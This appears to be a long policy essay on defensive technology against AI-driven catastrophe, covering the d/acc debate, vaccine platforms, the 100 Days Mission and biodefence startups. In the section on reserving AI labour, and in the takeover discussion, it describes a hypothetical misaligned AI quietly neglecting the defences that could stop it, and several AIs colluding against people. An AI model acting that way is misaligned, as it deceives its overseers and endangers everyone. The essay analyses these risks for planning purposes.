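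*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which a superintelligent AI system kills almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) relies on several layers of defence. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a general boost to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He says this sort of reduction would stop even measles. One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the average would fall to between 0.7 and 1, and an outbreak shrinks when the average is below 1.

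That calculation leaves little room for error. If only half of the places where people meet had cleaner air, and people mixed evenly, the cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The total reduction would be about sevenfold, and measles would keep spreading. The measures also overlap, because people who quarantine early do most of their remaining infecting at home, where filters in schools and offices don't help. Buterin offered the figures as rough guesses, though, and thinks much better ones are possible.

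Using more suppliers may not make the layers of defense independent. In the forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the commenter abramdemski pointed out that even hundreds of top AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data. Three security startups that build on similar models could therefore share blind spots. Different kinds of defense, such as a filter, a paper backup and a guard at the door, are less likely to fail for the same reason.

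### When there may be only three years

Buterin's strongest critics say there isn't time for this approach. As *d/acc* presents their argument, AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, so speeding up good technology is not enough and governments must also slow the dangerous kind. By November 2026 the timelines had shortened, and *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes people who think AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. A startup can spend that long getting its first large customers. A new vaccine needs trials and factories, and software maintainers already receive more reports of flaws than they can fix.

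As a milder measure, Buterin proposes making owners of hijacked equipment liable, which would push the hospitals in the example to buy protection sooner without an official choosing the product for them. He would also consider holding users, companies that offer AI as a service, and developers liable, since many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He admits that liability would not restrain armies. It is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working court to hear the case.

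His stronger answer is the pause he proposed for industrial AI chips. He argues that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That ratio is surely too high for most kinds of work, but emergencies make people move faster, and a company with a tested product and a factory could use such a year much better than a company with only a plan. Startups that look premature now might therefore turn out to be useful.

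A critic quoted by Coinlive called the pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be hard, but thought it would be easier than other pauses because the chips would enforce it. Governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. Only chips made with the switch would stop, so manufacturers would first have to replace much of the existing stock, which would take a long time. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

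Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, had proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. An extra decade would probably help defensive companies more than any improvement to their products, but no startup can bring that about. Founders can, however, choose products that people could install soon. If AGI is three years away, a better air filter that fits existing buildings is worth more than an excellent vaccine technology that needs ten years of development.

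### A superintelligent attacker

So far the attackers have been people with AI tools. Toner says her argument for adaptation does not cover AI systems that take over by themselves, because humanity has no experience of adapting to something more capable than itself.

Buterin thinks defence can help there too. His main complaint is that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings. He also expects software to favour defenders eventually, because developers with very capable AI tools would find all the serious flaws before releasing their code. Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already held a powerful position, if they made an attack very likely to fail at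 least partly.

He sets three conditions: the leading AI must not control the local authorities in charge of physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. To meet the third, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. In the short term, he would settle for giving these assistants to politicians, officials and others who make the most important decisions.

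The critics first replied that a superintelligent system could choose a better method of attack than any human could predict. Protection against known viruses would be little help against a weapon nobody had thought of. Mowshowitz made a similar point about the discoveries in cryptography, warning that AI will gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance".

Some defences depend less on predicting the attack. A good air filter removes new viruses as well as old ones, and a correct mathematical proof that a program never reveals its passwords rules out both obvious and clever attacks. But the proof doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an employee. Buterin also concedes that his biological defences don't deal with mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune systems might not recognise).

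A more serious difficulty is that the defences in this scenario also rely on AI systems. Kokotajlo asked who would build the loyal assistants if nobody had learned how to make an AI system loyal to anyone. He also thought a six-month lead would probably be enough for a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not want) to beat the systems defending against it. Tom Davidson disagreed because physical infrastructure takes years to build, which makes a six-month lead matter less. Lukas Finnveden warned that several misaligned AI systems might cooperate against people and divide the gains, so having many AI companies would not necessarily help.

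The central disagreement is whether a trustworthy AI will exist that is nearly as powerful as the leading one. Defensive companies could use such an AI, and slow physical construction would give them time. Without one, better vaccines and patches are unlikely to change the outcome. Kokotajlo admitted that events would probably be messier than in his scenario, but still thought humanity's position would be grim once governments trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

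This also affects how people think about open models. Releasing a powerful model openly lengthens the exposed period if the danger is a criminal waiting for a cheap copy, but wide access to good models may make defence possible if the danger is one AI system far ahead of all the others. Buterin worries more about the second danger than Toner does in her essay. His alternative, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), combines public access to models with distributed defences and oversight across borders. Kokotajlo, who disagrees with him about much else, accepts that opposing open models in general has become riskier.

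### Reserving AI labour for defence

AI developers could help close the gap by reserving part of their models' labour for defence. The supply of this labour depends on how much text the models can generate and how useful that text is, and both are growing. A developer can sell the labour to customers or use it to build better AI, which then supplies more labour. Under this proposal, the developer would also pledge a substantial share to research on controlling AI, better rules for governing it, and defences in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

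If a developer's models did the work of 100,000 researchers, 5% of their time spent on defence would equal the work of 5,000 people, far more than a startup could hire. This labour would help most with software and design. It could do less to speed up clinical trials or shorten the months it takes to persuade a hospital to change its systems, so the companies that deliver the defences would still matter.

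Developers would have to make the pledge early, because once the labour is very valuable they will be tempted to sell all of it. They could write the pledge into their charters or give control of the reserved share to a separate body. A company that keeps its promise would also have less labour left than its competitors for improving its own models. Developers could address this by agreeing on a common share through an industry group. However, the best-known precedent for such a pledge is discouraging. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI, and it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

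The AI might also not do the work honestly. Kokotajlo imagined a misaligned system that runs many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that could stop it. Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 best ideas, asking human experts separately for theirs, and treating a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that this would show whether the AI was misaligned, because experts already disagree with AI companies' priorities without taking that as proof of bad intent. He was more hopeful about a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI and insisted on the work. Any developer that makes this pledge should probably have outsiders choose some of the projects.

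### Tools that help both sides

Defensive companies can also help attackers, and people worry about this most in biology. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* presents and then criticises the hopeful view that if everyone had ready access to vaccines and treatments, starting a successful pandemic would be much harder and people would depend less on difficult rules for DNA-making machines. It also quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology".

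Moulange draws on research by the think tank RAND to explain this asymmetry. Pathogens copy themselves, while somebody has to manufacture and distribute every dose of vaccine. One vial of a dangerous organism costs much less than billions of doses. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and can keep trying, while defenders have to stop every attempt that could cause a pandemic. But defenders have far more money and can mostly work in the open.

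A tool that helps both sides equally may therefore still make the world more dangerous. Moulange's example is AI for designing proteins. It can improve a vaccine about as easily as it can worsen a disease, and the attacker still has all the other advantages. He prefers tools for tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it, which give attackers nothing and might deter them. To tell the two kinds of tool apart in advance, he borrows two questions from Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive: how long would a rival state need to turn the technology into a weapon after hearing of it, and how long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources need?

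A company can reduce the danger by controlling who gets its product. Moulange wants approved defenders to have early access, and *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests secure facilities for trusted users, but also notes that ideas spread even when access to a product is restricted. Restricting access also slows sales, so a company with a dual-use product may have to leave people unprotected for longer to reduce the risk of misuse.

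### False comfort

Defensive products might also give AI developers an excuse to go faster. People who feel safer take more risks, which engineers call risk compensation. In the hospital example, if the product arrives six months earlier but a developer responds by releasing a dangerous model nine months earlier, the hospitals would be exposed for three months longer than before.

Buterin's latest essay discusses an argument for acceleration that defensive products could strengthen. Scott Alexander wants to leave room for a plan in which careful AI companies build very powerful systems as fast as they can, then use their lead to make those systems safe. Buterin replies that this amounts to the cruder argument that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. Neither argument depends on defensive startups, but a developer that can point to vaccine platforms and automatic patching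 will find it easier to say that the world is ready for such systems.

It's hard to tell how strong the effect is. AI companies were racing before there were many defensive startups, and would probably continue without them. Buterin supports both defence and delay, and notes that some secure hardware could both protect computers and help countries verify a treaty on AI chips. Still, a developer that uses defences to justify a release should have to show that people have installed them. It could promise, for example, not to release a model that can break into hospital software until 80% of hospitals have protection. Announcing a grant to a security startup costs the developer much less, but protects nobody until people use the product.

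### Is it close to a free lunch?

Clifford's remark that better defence is "close to a free lunch" is mostly right as a claim about political disagreement, because people who want AI paused and people who oppose any pause can both want cleaner air in schools. Many defences also cost less and restrict people less than trying to permanently stop dangerous AI from spreading.

Defensive technology still has drawbacks. Buyers often pay for protection that mostly benefits other people, which is Nielsen's point about public goods. The supply of people who understand AI and security is also limited, so an engineer who joins a startup may be leaving safety research that mattered more.

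The remark fits some products much better than others. Air filtration comes close to fitting it because it helps against ordinary flu, is almost no use to attackers and is useful even if AGI never arrives. Post-quantum cryptography is similar, though it takes work to install and can help criminals keep secrets. Tools for finding software flaws or designing proteins fit less well because attackers can use them too.

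## How vaccine platforms work and how fast they can be

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless version or piece of a pathogen, so that the body is ready if the real one arrives. The part the immune system learns to recognise is the antigen. With a vaccine platform, only the antigen changes from one vaccine to the next, so a company can keep its manufacturing process, trained staff, safety records and some of its regulators' confidence.

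Covid-19 is still the benchmark for how much time this saves. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the sequence of their vaccine two days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The first authorisation went to Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome became public. By then the world had recorded more than 65 million cases and 1.6 million deaths. The 326-day count comes from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), published by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics.

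Designing the vaccine took two of those 326 days, and 261 came after the first person had received an experimental dose. Even if an AI model had designed a perfect vaccine in a second, the first authorisation would have come only two days earlier.

### Finding the virus and choosing the antigen

Before anyone can design a vaccine, a doctor has to notice something odd and send a sample to a laboratory. Sequencing machines can then read the virus's genome within a day or so, but the long delays usually come earlier. On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type. The test that health workers routinely use in Ebola outbreaks does not detect Bundibugyo, which caused a significant delay, according to *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat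 (IPPS). AI can search disease reports for unusual patterns and pick out animal viruses that seem likely to jump to people, but someone still has to draw blood, and the clinic needs a laboratory to send it to.

Next, the designers choose an antigen. For the Covid virus they chose the spike, the protein it uses to enter cells. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* describes how they used the published genome to identify the spike's sequence early. The spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and many of the most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand. The two days of design relied on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses, in which researchers had found that swapping two of the protein's building blocks would hold it in that shape.

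With a less familiar virus, this step could take much longer. Scientists have had the genome of HIV since 1985, but there is still no licensed vaccine, largely because the virus changes quickly and its weak points are well hidden. AI design could save years in a case like this.

Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that RFdiffusion3, an open-source program for designing proteins atom by atom, runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor. Other researchers used an RFdiffusion model to design proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do. A protein that binds a virus is the starting point for a treatment or a test, but a vaccine has to make the body produce its own antibodies. Teran also found that biological AI models still struggle to predict what mutations do to a virus, especially in cases that differ from their training data, which may well include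 a new pandemic virus.

AI has a better record at choosing among known antigens. Every year the World Health Organization (WHO) picks the influenza strains for the next season's vaccine, months before anyone knows which will spread. VaxSeer, a system from MIT, predicts which strains will dominate and how well a candidate vaccine would match them. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) notes that VaxSeer's choices beat the WHO's in nine of ten seasons. That figure is for one type of influenza, H3N2; for H1N1, VaxSeer matched or beat the WHO in six of ten. The researchers scored the choices for past seasons using the strains that had circulated and laboratory tests of how well antibodies recognised them, so the result doesn't show how many people would have avoided flu.

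The best human evidence for a computer-designed vaccine comes from SKYCovione, which South Korea approved in 2022. It displays pieces of the Covid spike on a protein particle that University of Washington researchers designed by computer before the recent wave of AI tools. In a trial of about 4,000 adults, it produced roughly three times as many neutralising antibodies, which block infection, as AstraZeneca's vaccine. Its approval came a year and a half after Pfizer-BioNTech's.

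### Covering a whole family of viruses

Developers can do some of the design work before an outbreak. One approach is to make a prototype vaccine for at least one member of every dangerous virus family, test it in people, and adapt it when a related virus appears. But progress is slow. According to IPPS's latest scorecard, only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous edition. Two entered phase 2, for Ebola and Rift Valley fever, and one entered phase 3, for mpox.

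A more ambitious approach is a single vaccine for the whole family. In 2022 a team led from Caltech attached pieces of spike from eight related coronaviruses to tiny particles, mixing them so that neighbouring pieces usually differed. This favours immune cells that recognise features the viruses share. The vaccine protected mice against the original SARS virus, which was not one of the eight, while a version with pieces from the Covid virus alone did not.

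A vaccine like this could be ready before an outbreak. But protection in mice often fails to carry over to people, and in January 2026 IPPS still described CEPI's work on broadly protective coronavirus vaccines as prototypes. The US government has also ended several programmes for next-generation coronavirus vaccines. Even if a vaccine worked, healthy people would have to take it, and somebody would have to pay for it, before they had a particular reason to worry.

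### Encoding and manufacture

An mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, the molecule that cells use as instructions for making a protein. The recipient's own cells use it to make the antigen, which the vaccine itself doesn't contain.

Developers first write an RNA sequence that encodes the antigen. Many sequences encode the same protein, but they differ in how long the RNA lasts and how much protein a cell makes from it. Machine learning helps developers choose among them. Enzymes then copy the sequence from a DNA template into RNA, without living cells. Machines purify the RNA and mix it with fatty molecules, which form tiny particles around it. These particles protect the RNA and carry it into cells, which make the antigen from it for a few days before it breaks down. To make a vaccine against another virus, manufacturers change the template and keep nearly everything else the same.

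A viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry the gene for the antigen into cells. Oxford's ChAdOx1 platform, the basis of the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, uses a chimpanzee virus that scientists altered so that it cannot multiply in people. Manufacturers have to grow the vector in living cells, starting from a carefully checked supply called a master virus seed stock. In 2026 CEPI committed up to $3.2 million to the non-profit IAVI for the work needed to produce such a stock for a Bundibugyo vaccine. A vector may work less well in people already immune to it.

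A protein vaccine contains the antigen itself. Developers have to engineer cells that produce the antigen, purify it without damaging its shape, and often add an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, so protein vaccines usually take the longest to develop. But many of them keep well in an ordinary refrigerator, while the first mRNA vaccine against Covid needed storage at about −70°C.

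The first Bundibugyo vaccine to reach volunteers in 2026 was Oxford's viral vector vaccine, just ahead of Moderna's mRNA vaccine, although Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* describes mRNA as a very rapid path from design to manufacture. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials. An experienced manufacturer can matter as much as the type of platform, and IPPS concludes that no platform suits every outbreak.

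AI can help a factory raise its output and spot bad batches. It helps less with deliveries of enzymes, fats and sterile equipment, which manufacturers in poorer countries often wait a long time for. Laboratory work is also hard to automate fully. Teran describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. He adds that such automated laboratories can handle particular workflows but not all of a human researcher's tasks.

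Paying to manufacture a vaccine "at risk", before anyone knows whether it works, can save time, but the doses are wasted if it fails. The Serum Institute stockpiled 620,000 doses of the Bundibugyo vaccine this way, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75*.

### Trials, approval and delivery

Developers normally test a vaccine in animals before testing it in people. During the Covid pandemic, regulators let some animal studies run alongside human trials, because earlier vaccines on the same platforms had provided safety data. AI models may eventually replace some animal tests, though regulators will want evidence that the models' predictions hold for a new vaccine.

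Phase 1 trials check safety and immune response in a small group, such as the 50 healthy adults in the trial of Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine. Phase 2 trials test more people and compare doses. Phase 3 trials measure efficacy, which is how much less often vaccinated people fall ill than unvaccinated people.

Pfizer and BioNTech's phase 3 trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. The main result came from 170 people who caught Covid, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Because the groups were about the same size, the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The researchers could not calculate this until enough people had fallen ill. AI can help them recruit volunteers, choose places where cases are about to rise and analyse the results within hours. But a full immune response takes two to three weeks to develop, and researchers cannot ethically speed up the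 infections.

Good trial design can shorten the time needed to test a vaccine. The Bundibugyo efficacy trial, Tumaini, enrols contacts of confirmed patients. They face a much higher risk than the general population, so researchers need fewer volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. The same trial also tests several vaccines.

A regulator then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. During Covid, regulators reviewed data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. AI can draft and translate application documents, and 19 regulators have joined a pilot of a shared system that includes AI translation. Officials still have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable when a vaccine will go to millions of healthy people.

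After that, factories fill sterile vials with vaccine, trucks and planes keep the vials cold, and health workers find the people who need the shots. Lurie and Kelland write that disease surveillance and contact tracing in Congo were far too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign. AI can plan delivery routes, but it can't make the roads safe. Vaccines that need no refrigeration or needle would help more, though many of these have not yet reached human trials.

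### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 and G20 governments endorsed a goal now called the 100 Days Mission. Its aim is that within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, the world has accurate tests, a first set of treatments, and a vaccine with emergency authorisation that is ready for production at scale. The mission could therefore succeed on day 100 with hardly anyone vaccinated outside a trial.

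CEPI's plan allows about five weeks to adapt a prototype vaccine, eight weeks to test it in people and one week to authorise it. Eight weeks is too short for a normal efficacy trial, so regulators would authorise the vaccine for people at the highest risk based on a promising immune response, and efficacy data would follow. This requires knowing which immune response predicts protection, which researchers don't yet know for many viruses.

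CEPI estimated that developers could cut the Covid vaccine timeline from 326 days to between 250 and 300 by combining the best methods of 2020, if regulators still required phase 3 results before people outside a trial received the vaccine. Much of the further reduction from 250 days to 100 comes from accepting less evidence before that point. That may be a reasonable trade in a severe pandemic, but it would be a bad one if the vaccine turned out to make the disease worse, as some experimental vaccines have.

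The Bundibugyo outbreak became the first big test of the mission. The WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026. The table compares the response with the Covid response and with CEPI's plan.

| Step | Covid-19, days after the genome became public | Bundibugyo, days after the emergency declaration | CEPI's 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose in a human trial | 65 | 68 | About 35 |
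| First dose of a purpose-built vaccine in an efficacy trial | About 138 | 197 | After authorisation |
| First authorisation | 326 | None by day 197 | About 100 |

Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, compare the Bundibugyo response with the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, when the wait for the first trial dose was more than twice as long. But the wait for Bundibugyo was no shorter than for Covid in 2020, despite six more years of platform development. Oxford began an efficacy trial of its Covid vaccine in late May 2020, and its Bundibugyo vaccine took about two months longer to reach that stage. Counting the Covid response from its emergency declaration on 30 January 2020, as for Bundibugyo, would make it look another 19 days faster. The comparison with Covid is a little unfair, since Covid drew enormous sums of money and the Bundibugyo trial is taking place in a poor region with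 a weak health system, although many outbreaks begin in such regions.

Efficacy testing of Oxford's vaccine began on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against Zaire Ebola, had been in the same trial since October to see whether it also protects against Bundibugyo. By 29 November, the DRC had confirmed 12,366 cases, including 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026).

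IPPS had already written in January that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Excluding two diseases newly added to the count, funding for research on priority diseases other than Covid fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year. Spending on general-purpose vaccine platforms rose by 30% that year, mostly because of the US government, but in August 2025 it cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. A startup with a good platform depends on trial networks, factories and regulators that it cannot pay for alone, and public money for that system has become less reliable.

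### Twenty doublings or five

Early in an outbreak, each infected person infects several others and cases grow exponentially. If there are N₀ cases at the start and they double every d days, the number after t days is:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose cases double every 5 days. In 100 days they double 20 times, so each initial case becomes about a million (2^20). If masks, clean air and other barriers lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, cases double only 5 times in 100 days, and each initial case becomes 32 (2^5).

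The table compares a vaccine that arrives after 100 days with one that arrives as late as the first Covid vaccine.

| Doubling time | Growth in cases after 100 days | Growth in cases after 326 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days (no barriers) | About 1,000,000-fold | Everyone would have had the disease long before |
| 20 days (with barriers) | 32-fold | About 80,000-fold |

Barriers and a slow vaccine lead to fewer cases by the time the vaccine arrives than a fast vaccine without barriers. The barriers don't need to be perfect. If each infected person passes the disease on after about five days, a 5-day doubling time means that each case leads to two others on average. Cutting transmission by about 40% reduces that to about 1.19 (2^(5/20)), which lengthens the doubling time to 20 days. A cut of more than 50% would make the outbreak shrink.

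If cases double every 5 days, detecting an outbreak or delivering a vaccine 20 days sooner means starting with one-sixteenth as many cases. Early detection also lets people put up barriers sooner, and contact tracers may still be able to find every infected person.

These numbers are only a guide, because no outbreak keeps growing at the same rate. People become immune, run out of others to infect, or stay at home when the news gets bad. Covid cases doubled every few days in many cities in early 2020. But even if all 65 million recorded cases had grown from a single one, cases would have doubled only 26 times in 326 days, or once every 12 or 13 days on average. The calculation also assumes that the barriers work from the first day, when few people would know that they needed them. Growth can also continue after authorisation. If making and delivering enough doses takes another 20 days, and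 cases still double every 5 days, the outbreak grows another 16-fold.

Ebola spreads much more slowly than the virus in the example. The Congolese outbreak reached 12,366 cases, which would mean an average doubling time of about two weeks even if it had grown from a single confirmed case on the day it was declared. Even with the virus spreading this slowly, thousands of people died before the efficacy trial of the first purpose-built vaccine began.

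### Why many researchers put barriers first

The time it takes to develop a vaccine is a large part of why many biosecurity researchers rank detection, masks and clean air ahead of vaccines. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is one of the best-known advocates of this ranking. Developers can't finish a vaccine until they know the pathogen, whereas a well-fitting respirator blocks airborne particles whatever virus they carry. A hospital can store respirators for years and hand them out on the first day of an outbreak, without an efficacy trial for each new disease.

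In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a world built in this order. It is 2042, and a laboratory has just sequenced a new virus. Earlier threats came to nothing because wastewater monitoring and social media analysis caught them early, but this one looks worse. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. Owners of pocket air testers can already download an update that detects the virus, and instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary hospital equipment will follow within weeks. Most people do nothing because filters and ventilation already protect the buildings they use.

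Two months later the outbreak is over. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeped and stayed at home if they tested positive, which was enough to make cases fall. Simulations suggest that twenty years earlier, the same virus might have been five times worse than Covid. The vaccine played no part in ending the outbreak, though it would have mattered if the other measures had failed.

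The numbers are plausible if the buildings' air filters reduce transmission enough. If the 60% who follow the protocol never infect anyone and everyone else behaves as usual, transmission falls to 40% of its previous level. The outbreak then shrinks only if filtering has already brought the average below 2.5 new infections per case. Compliance matters less as the filters get better. The most optimistic detail is probably the air tester, since a cheap device would have to detect a new virus from one breath, a day after a laboratory had sequenced it.

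There are still good arguments for vaccine platforms. Barriers that lengthen the doubling time from 5 days to 20 only delay an outbreak. Cases would double 20 times in 400 days instead of 100, so something else has to end the outbreak in the meantime. Some barriers are also expensive and exhausting to keep up, while a vaccinated nurse has some protection even when her mask slips. Air filters do little against diseases that spread mainly in other ways. Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died, often while relatives are caring for them. In Congo, good tests, protective clothing and a vaccine would all help more than clean air.

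Detection and barriers deserve priority against a fast airborne virus, while the case for vaccines is stronger against a slower disease or in a long epidemic. A funder can support both, but based on this arithmetic, a vaccine startup that promises to save ten days of design work probably offers less than it seems to.

### Harder cases

All of this assumes one pathogen and a population that wants protection. An attacker might release several pathogens, and people might refuse to be vaccinated.

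Someone could alter a virus so that immunity from earlier infections or vaccines no longer works well. Developers can usually update a platform vaccine by copying the changed antigen, as Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech did for the Omicron variant of Covid, which had many changes in its spike. But regulators approved the first updated vaccine about nine months after scientists identified Omicron, even though they already knew the product well and the factories were running. A virus that kept changing at that pace would stay ahead of the updates. A pathogen with no known protective antigen would be an even harder problem, one that HIV researchers have not solved in four decades. Current AI models are poor at predicting viral mutations, which limits attackers as well as defenders, but that may not last.

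An attacker could also release several pathogens at once. A platform company could fairly easily design several vaccines in parallel, and a single mRNA vaccine can encode more than one antigen. But all the vaccines would need the same factories, vials, trial sites and regulators. If the world could make 600 million doses a month, three pathogens would leave 200 million for each. In August 2026 CEPI still needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep its programme against just one virus on track. Clean air and respirators would work against all the airborne pathogens, which is probably the strongest argument for putting them first in preparing for a deliberate attack.

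Many people may also refuse the vaccine. IPPS lists hesitancy and misinformation among the main barriers to vaccine development, because companies have less reason to invest in products that people may not take. A vaccine developed in 100 days, with efficacy data still to come, would be especially easy to distrust. Buterin thinks that compulsory vaccination during Covid increased distrust, and that the political backlash may last for decades. Publishing the recipe, as he proposes, would let independent scientists check what is in the vaccine, but it is unlikely to persuade most people who refuse vaccines.

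Partial uptake of a vaccine can still help if it is combined with other measures. The virus in the example passes from one person to two others on average, so a vaccine that prevents 90% of infections would stop the growth on its own if about 56% of people accepted it. If only 40% did, each case would still lead to 1.28 others (2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9)), and the outbreak would continue. Adding air filters that cut transmission by 30% would lower that number to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. With the filters but no vaccine, it would be 1.4. People also refuse masks, but a school can install filters without persuading every parent.

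## Companies building defences against AI-enabled biological threats

The founders of the newest biodefence companies expect AI to let far more people make dangerous pathogens. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) put the cost of synthesising a pathogen at under $100,000 and point out that AI models can beat experts on laboratory troubleshooting tests. They argue that the physical infrastructure for defence can't grow nearly as fast as AI improves.

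The $100,000 figure comes from Canadian researchers who rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA. They were experienced virologists, so the figure indicates what the work costs people who already know how to do it. The threat depends heavily on whether an AI model can substitute for that experience.

Some people seem to want AI's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude for such help. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude everywhere, so some of them may have hidden their location just to get access. We also can't tell much from the number of requests about whether the answers would have made anyone more dangerous.

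### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions.

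Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to pick from the inventory. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
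|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people with full attendance records | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI really made no difference.

AI had no significant effect on the main measure, but only nine people in the whole trial completed all three tasks. The researchers calculated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold boost from these models, but weak evidence against a doubling.

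The people with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

An attacker would have a harder job than the participants, who did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But the trial measured only the chance that an attempt succeeds. If AI also encourages more people to try, the expected harm could rise even if none of them becomes more competent.

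### Stronger models and better users

The trial ended in August 2025, and its models are now well out of date. Anthropic had already released one of them, Claude Opus 4, under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a beginner make a weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

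In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* that Cisco researchers found no AI model that fully resisted questions about bioweapons.

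Trained scientists may gain more than beginners. In December 2025, OpenAI and the startup Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a standard DNA cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Cloning was one of the tasks the novices in the trial struggled with most, partly because they could not tell when a model was wrong. A defensive company can therefore reasonably justify its work without claiming that a chatbot will turn a beginner into a bioterrorist. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and some trained biologists would be more useful than another written test.

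### Red Queen Bio

Hannu Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko had been building the mRNA company HelixNano since 2016. A project with OpenAI convinced them that AI models could become better drug designers than people, and that the same models might design better viruses. In 2025 they spun Red Queen Bio out of HelixNano as a public benefit corporation. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised the company, announced the spin-out and a $15 million seed round led by OpenAI. Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures also invested. By September 2026 Red Queen Bio had raised $36 million.

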